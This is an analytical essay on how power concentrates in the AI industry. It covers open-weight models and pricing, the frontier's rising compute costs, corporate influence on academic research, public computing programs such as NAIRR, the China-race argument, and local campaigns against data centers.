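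Renting an open model differs from renting a closed one, though, because any company with enough chips can offer an open model, while only the developer and its chosen partners can offer a closed one. Gundlach and colleagues expect this competition to keep the price of open models close to the cost of the hardware. Customers can also change hosts without changing models, and no one can take back a model they have already downloaded. Microsoft's 2023 threat to developers over Bing data would have had no force if they had been using a file on their own machines. Open weights therefore remove much of the model developer's power but almost none of the chipmaker's.

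AI Now's 2023 criticism of openness was partly about companies that called models "open" when outsiders could only send them requests through the company's own servers. AI Now was right to object, but the objection doesn't apply to weights that anyone can download. Its comparison with Google's Android has held up better. Google made its phone software more open than Apple's, and British regulators found that this still strengthened Google's hold on the mobile business. Amazon could gain in a similar way from Ergo, since customers who want to run it may well rent Amazon's chips.

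The other reply to falling prices is that staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. In their example, computing gets 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. The 3- to 18-fold range is uncertain because each test had only about five to seven record-holders, but developers' spending shows a similar trend. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

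Varoquaux and colleagues had predicted something like this. They cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount people burned. Their example from AI is AlexNet, which made computing much more efficient, and developers responded by buying more of it. This benefits chipmakers and cloud providers, who can sell more computing even as each answer gets cheaper.

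Closed developers also benefit from falling costs. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that this makes open models less of a threat than they appear. In Gundlach and colleagues' data for late 2025, open models occupied most of the low and middle price range, and closed models had the top scores. But GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind the 725-fold price drop, is closed, so a company with top-scoring models can evidently compete on low prices too.

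### Which tasks need the frontier

For some tasks, a model only has to be good enough. A clinic that transcribes consultations needs accurate text and gains nothing from software that can also prove theorems. Once an open model does the job, the clinic can keep using it for years while the price falls. Varoquaux and colleagues report that the online travel company Booking.com found that, beyond a certain point, better models stopped bringing it more business.

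Other tasks are competitive. A company defending its network needs tools at least as good as the attackers', so a six-month lag matters in cybersecurity even if the older model would have been impressive two years earlier. The same is probably true for software firms racing to ship a product and laboratories trying to publish first. These users have to keep buying from whoever leads. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of the best models keeps rising, access could narrow to a smaller group with large budgets.

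Nobody seems to have measured how much of the demand for AI falls on each side of this line. Most everyday uses look like the clinic's, which suggests that cheap and open models will free more users than AI Now expected in 2023. But most of the spending may be on the other side, since businesses pay Anthropic billions of dollars a quarter even though open models a few months older cost much less.

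### Doubting AI's abilities and fearing its power

These scholars often say that AI works much worse than its sellers claim. In 2023 the AI Now Institute pointed to "manifold examples" of large models failing to give meaningful answers. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" language from its training data. Varoquaux and colleagues called general intelligence an "illusory, and unattainable goal".

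The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the stronger versions of this view. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that the proof came with a version for a proof-checking program, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. METR found that public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. One can still hold that these models don't grasp meaning, but that would imply that a system can do original mathematics without grasping meaning, and the parrot comparison would then give little guidance about what large models can do.

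Some evidence still supports the skeptics. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

The new results weaken the case for small models as a substitute. Giving up large models is much harder to recommend if they can prove theorems that small models can't than if they offer little beyond hype. But the same results strengthen the argument about power, because if the best tools take billions of dollars of computing to build, their owners have something that others can't easily do without. AI Now would make a stronger case if it conceded more about what AI can do.

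The scholars answer that a system can give its owner power even where it works badly. Varoquaux and colleagues cite reporting that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny patients care, which led to a class action. The complaint alleges that over 90 percent of the denials patients challenged were reversed, but that very few patients appealed. UnitedHealth has said that it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage. If the allegations are true, the algorithm's errors didn't weaken the insurer's power over its patients and may have saved it money.

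That answer works for patients, job applicants and tenants, who don't choose the system and often can't refuse it. It works less well for businesses that buy AI, because they can stop paying for a tool that fails them, unless a contract or the cost of switching prevents them from leaving. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that many businesses find its models work.

Cheap and open models help businesses that buy AI much more than the people it is used on. They give a business a second supplier and a better price. But a patient gains nothing when an insurer moves its algorithm from a rented cloud to a free model on its own servers. Patients could even lose, because small insurers that once couldn't afford such a system now can.

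## Whether universities and governments can act as a check

When patients can't refuse an insurer's algorithm, researchers could examine it and governments could stop it if necessary, unless they depend too much on the companies they would have to confront. Whittaker's 2021 article is mostly about academic capture, in which an industry shapes the questions and findings of researchers who depend on it.

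### How dependence could shape research

Whittaker argues that ambitious academics turn to companies for computing and data because the most admired work in AI uses large models, and few universities have the resources these models need. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of the other ties in her article, including company-sponsored PhD programs and company offices on campus. In her account, researchers who rely on such ties learn to praise the technology and keep their distance from its critics. Lawmakers still treat these researchers as neutral experts because they work for universities, and the researchers' support helps the companies win public money.

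Companies can influence academic research without anyone publishing a false result. A professor might study how to make a large model more accurate instead of whether hospitals should use it, because the first project comes with free computing. If enough professors make the same choice, nobody gathers the evidence about hospital use.

One of Whittaker's examples is a program on fairness in AI that Amazon funded jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American academic science. The NSF said Amazon would have no part in choosing who won the grants. But Amazon helped choose the topic, which was fairness rather than, for example, the market power of companies like Amazon.

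*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla, 2020) compares tech companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's. It argues that both industries used grants to look responsible, influence what scientists studied, and find academics who would be useful to them.

### The Cold War comparison

Whittaker draws a comparison with the US military, which paid for much of university science during the Cold War. She writes that it used its influence "to punish whistleblowers, chill dissent" and encourage complacency about exaggerated claims. She cites a 1986 report that the Pentagon's research chief, Donald Hicks, didn't want to fund scientists who publicly rejected the department's aims. She also cites a report that the Army accused a critic of the "Star Wars" missile defense program of falsifying his credentials.

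The comparison between Pentagon and corporate sponsorship works well for expensive research. In both cases a rich sponsor decides which problems get costly equipment, and a critic risks losing access to it. The comparison is weaker for secrecy and punishment, because the Pentagon could classify research and withdraw security clearances, while a company has no such power over a professor. Companies also compete, so a researcher who falls out with Google can seek support from Microsoft. That helps a critic of one company's product more than someone who thinks the whole industry should stop building large models.

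Even the Pentagon didn't silence its critics. Thousands of scientists publicly pledged to refuse Star Wars money.

The two kinds of sponsor have since moved closer together. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, funded a new program at Yale on AI and "National Power". Wallach (2022), a technology ethicist at Yale, criticized the program and thought the tech industry's capture of universities was "nearing completion". This was an insider's impression, and he had no measurements to support it.

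### Gebru's departure from Google

The best-known case of a critic facing consequences happened inside a company. In late 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team and had submitted the *Stochastic Parrots* paper to a conference. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and wrote that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticized Google's treatment of women and minorities in an email to a group of colleagues.

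Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect, and objected to her email to colleagues. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had chosen to leave when Google didn't meet her conditions. He said that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models less wasteful and less biased.

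In both accounts, Google claimed the right to decide whether its staff could put their names on the paper. But Google couldn't suppress the paper, which the dispute had already made famous by the time it came out in March 2021.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. This is direct evidence of a company shaping published research, though only research by its own employees. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) found no evidence that academics funded by big tech companies have to follow the same guidelines, but suggested that the companies might well weigh their public image in a similar way when they approve grants.

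According to the AI Now Institute, Whittaker predicted after the dispute that work at independent institutes and work inside companies would become more clearly separate. Gebru founded DAIR a year after leaving Google, and told the Washington Post that she had found it easier to change Google's policies through outside pressure.

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Unlike in Gebru's case, both sides agree that the company fired them.

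DAIR avoids company money, but it still needs sponsors. Biometric Update reports that it started with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. AI Now also relies on foundation grants. These foundations don't sell AI, so the conflict of interest is smaller, but a foundation that funds research on corporate power may well want it to find that corporate power is a problem. Gebru planned to turn to other philanthropic sources if DAIR's research offended a funder. Academics with several company sponsors have much the same protection against losing one.

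### What researchers have measured

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) measured how far AI research had moved into companies. They combined hiring data from the Computing Research Association with records of conference papers, large models and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives the main results:

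| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

The figures for papers and benchmarks include joint work with universities, so the other 62 percent of papers in 2020 had no author from industry. Universities were still doing research, but they had largely stopped building the biggest models. In image recognition, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. In Canada, the national computing service could meet only about 20 percent of academics' demand for GPUs.

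Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic-only teams became rarer in the topics that need the most computing, and that more academics worked with open models that companies had already trained. The authors expected universities to play a smaller part in scrutinizing influential models as a result. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) sampled 100 papers from a leading conference on language research and found that they cited industry's models and other products at least three times as often as expected.

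All this shows that researchers depend on AI companies, but not that this dependence biases their findings, since a researcher can use Meta's model to show that it is unsafe.

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero directly tested whether industry ties were linked to researchers' conclusions, by comparing 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, against 13 percent of the others. There seems to be no comparable study of AI research. The closest evidence is a 2020 study, cited by Brookings, of what AI researchers work on. It found that those in companies concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing, and paid less attention to ethics and to uses such as health care.

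There is also some evidence on the other side. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* cites earlier research in which academics with industry funding published more, and their funding let them study newer and more interesting questions. Thompson's project at MIT takes grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, yet it still published figures on industry's dominance. AI Now might reply that one of the remedies in the Brookings article, cloud computing for academics, would benefit Microsoft.

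Whittaker's claim about what researchers study is therefore plausible and partly supported. Her claim that money changes what they conclude remains unproven for universities.

### Public computing for researchers

In 2021 a federal task force was planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give academics computing power and data. AI Now Institute and the New York research institute Data & Society (2021) asked it to reconsider. They argued that for years to come the government could get the computing power only from the large cloud companies, so a program meant to "democratize" AI would pay the firms that dominate it. They wanted the money to go instead to scholarships, to experts placed in federal agencies, and to fields such as law and history, whose research on AI needs little computing power.

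The task force's final plan, in 2023, called for $2.6 billion over six years. It set aside $2.25 billion for contracts, with at most $200 million per provider. The AI Now Institute granted that this approach was pragmatic in the short term, but predicted that it would entrench the existing cloud companies. If the cap applied to the whole program, however, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have received no more than $600 million between them, or 27 percent of the contract money.

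John Etchemendy of Stanford, who helped draft the original proposal, thought the money should go to cloud companies because they were doing the innovation and a public supercomputer center "would be obsolete within a few years." Other supporters care less about who supplies the computing. Brookings argues that academics need much more of it to build models in the public interest or check the companies' models. Mann Bruch (2026) points out that some scientific questions need more computing than any one laboratory has.

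The NAIRR program that followed looks different from the one AI Now feared. A pilot began in January 2024 and offered time on government supercomputers and resources from companies. It had reached more than 400 research teams and had 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of a public university, to run the program's operations. GovExec (2026) reports that the NSF is making the program permanent, and names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners.

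AI Now found a more realistic problem in the pilot's terms, where some companies offered computing credits only to certain kinds of institutions or for certain kinds of work. A company influences research when it chooses which projects can use its computing power, even if it earns nothing from the program.

New York has tried another approach with Empire AI, which combines $275 million from the state with $125 million from private donors to build a computing center for a group of universities. The center still has to buy its chips, most likely from Nvidia. Etchemendy's warning about obsolete machines also applies to the center, but mainly for training frontier models. Academics who want to test open models can do a lot with older chips.

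### The race with China

Governments have another reason to go easy on AI companies, which is the geopolitical advantage that AI Now describes. If Google is a national asset, a rule that restrains it seems to help China.

The companies have encouraged this view. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) quotes the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" from the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a 2018 congressional hearing. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that four competition bills in Congress threatened national security. Twelve former security officials sent a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to Big Tech. The US Chamber of Commerce used the race with China as an argument against a federal privacy bill.

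Self-interested people can still be right, so these ties don't refute the argument. A better reply is that China was restraining its own tech giants at the time, bringing competition cases against Alibaba and Tencent and passing new data laws. In his 2021 order on competition, President Biden also rejected the idea that America should tolerate monopolies at home to compete with foreign ones.

The geopolitical advantage has therefore not made the companies immune from legal action. American agencies sued Google and Meta despite the talk of a race, and won against Google. But government support for the industry has grown. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration reduces the risk of building data centers, opens foreign markets to American AI and buys stakes in key suppliers. A government that owns shares in a company can lose money when it regulates that company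 strictly. It also gains influence over the company as an owner, a different problem from the one AI Now described in 2023.

### From advising regulators to organizing

AI Now's strategy has changed with the politics since its members advised the FTC. The AI Now Institute quotes Kak as saying in 2025 that it had been "quite focused" on government policy, but that policy would fail unless people built power from below.

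*Artificial Power* is a plan for a political movement as well as an analysis. The AI Now Institute wants campaigners to talk about wages and prices instead of abstract risks. It calls organized labor the clearest protection, because unions can bargain over how employers use AI. It also wants strict rules that don't rely on companies to assess themselves, and closer links between campaigns on separate issues.

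Data centers are the most promising target because people can see them and a town or county can often refuse permission to build. The AI Now Institute points to higher energy costs, heavy water use, and tax breaks that bring few permanent jobs, and notes that free-market groups also dislike the tax breaks. Local activism led to pauses in construction in the Netherlands and Chile. In Indiana, a consumer group has called for a moratorium on the largest data centers, and in Memphis, residents have fought the pollution from Elon Musk's data center. AI Now followed the report with a data center policy toolkit in April 2026 and the People's AI Assembly in New York that October.

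Opponents of the projects say they are winning, and an opinion piece in Common Dreams claims that communities defeated more than $130 billion worth of them in 2026. That figure comes from a supporter of the campaigns, and a company that loses in one county can apply in another.

The campaigns could also work against AI Now's other aim, which is to make ownership less concentrated. If fewer data centers go up, computing becomes scarcer, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google can charge more for what they already have. A new cloud company with nothing built yet would suffer most. AI Now could answer that slowing large-scale AI justifies these effects, but a moratorium would slow growth without making ownership less concentrated.

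### Objections to stronger rules

Many economists worry that heavy regulation protects large companies, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more customers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found, for example, that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated.

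Some of AI Now's proposals avoid this problem. Obeying a ban on facial recognition costs a small company almost nothing, unless facial recognition is its business. But Kak and Myers West also want companies to show that they comply with the law before anyone finds harm, much as food and drug makers do. Drug trials are so expensive that small firms often sell promising drugs to large ones, and a similar requirement could reduce competition in AI. Lawmakers could apply it only to the largest developers, as the European Union does with some of its rules for digital platforms.

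A stronger government can also concentrate power. AI Now's 2023 chapter on China mentions the view that Beijing used competition cases to bring its technology companies into line with state policy. *Artificial Power* describes American officials using AI in immigration enforcement and to cut government agencies. AI Now's answer is to limit what both the state and companies may do with AI, and to rely more on unions and local campaigns. This position is consistent, but its structural remedies still need powerful federal agencies, and AI Now can't choose who runs them. The FTC, which AI Now members advised, has since come under new leadership.

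Others see an advantage in having few developers, since five laboratories are much easier for a regulator to inspect than five hundred. Kak and Myers West reply that a company everyone relies on becomes a single point of failure. They point out that many governments needed Big Tech's systems to carry out basic functions during the pandemic. A government agency will hesitate to shut down a service that its own work depends on.

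That reply is more convincing for cloud providers than for model developers. A government could closely monitor a handful of laboratories and still want them to have twenty cloud providers to choose from. But the benefit of having few laboratories may not last long, because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and no regulator can inspect everyone who downloads one.
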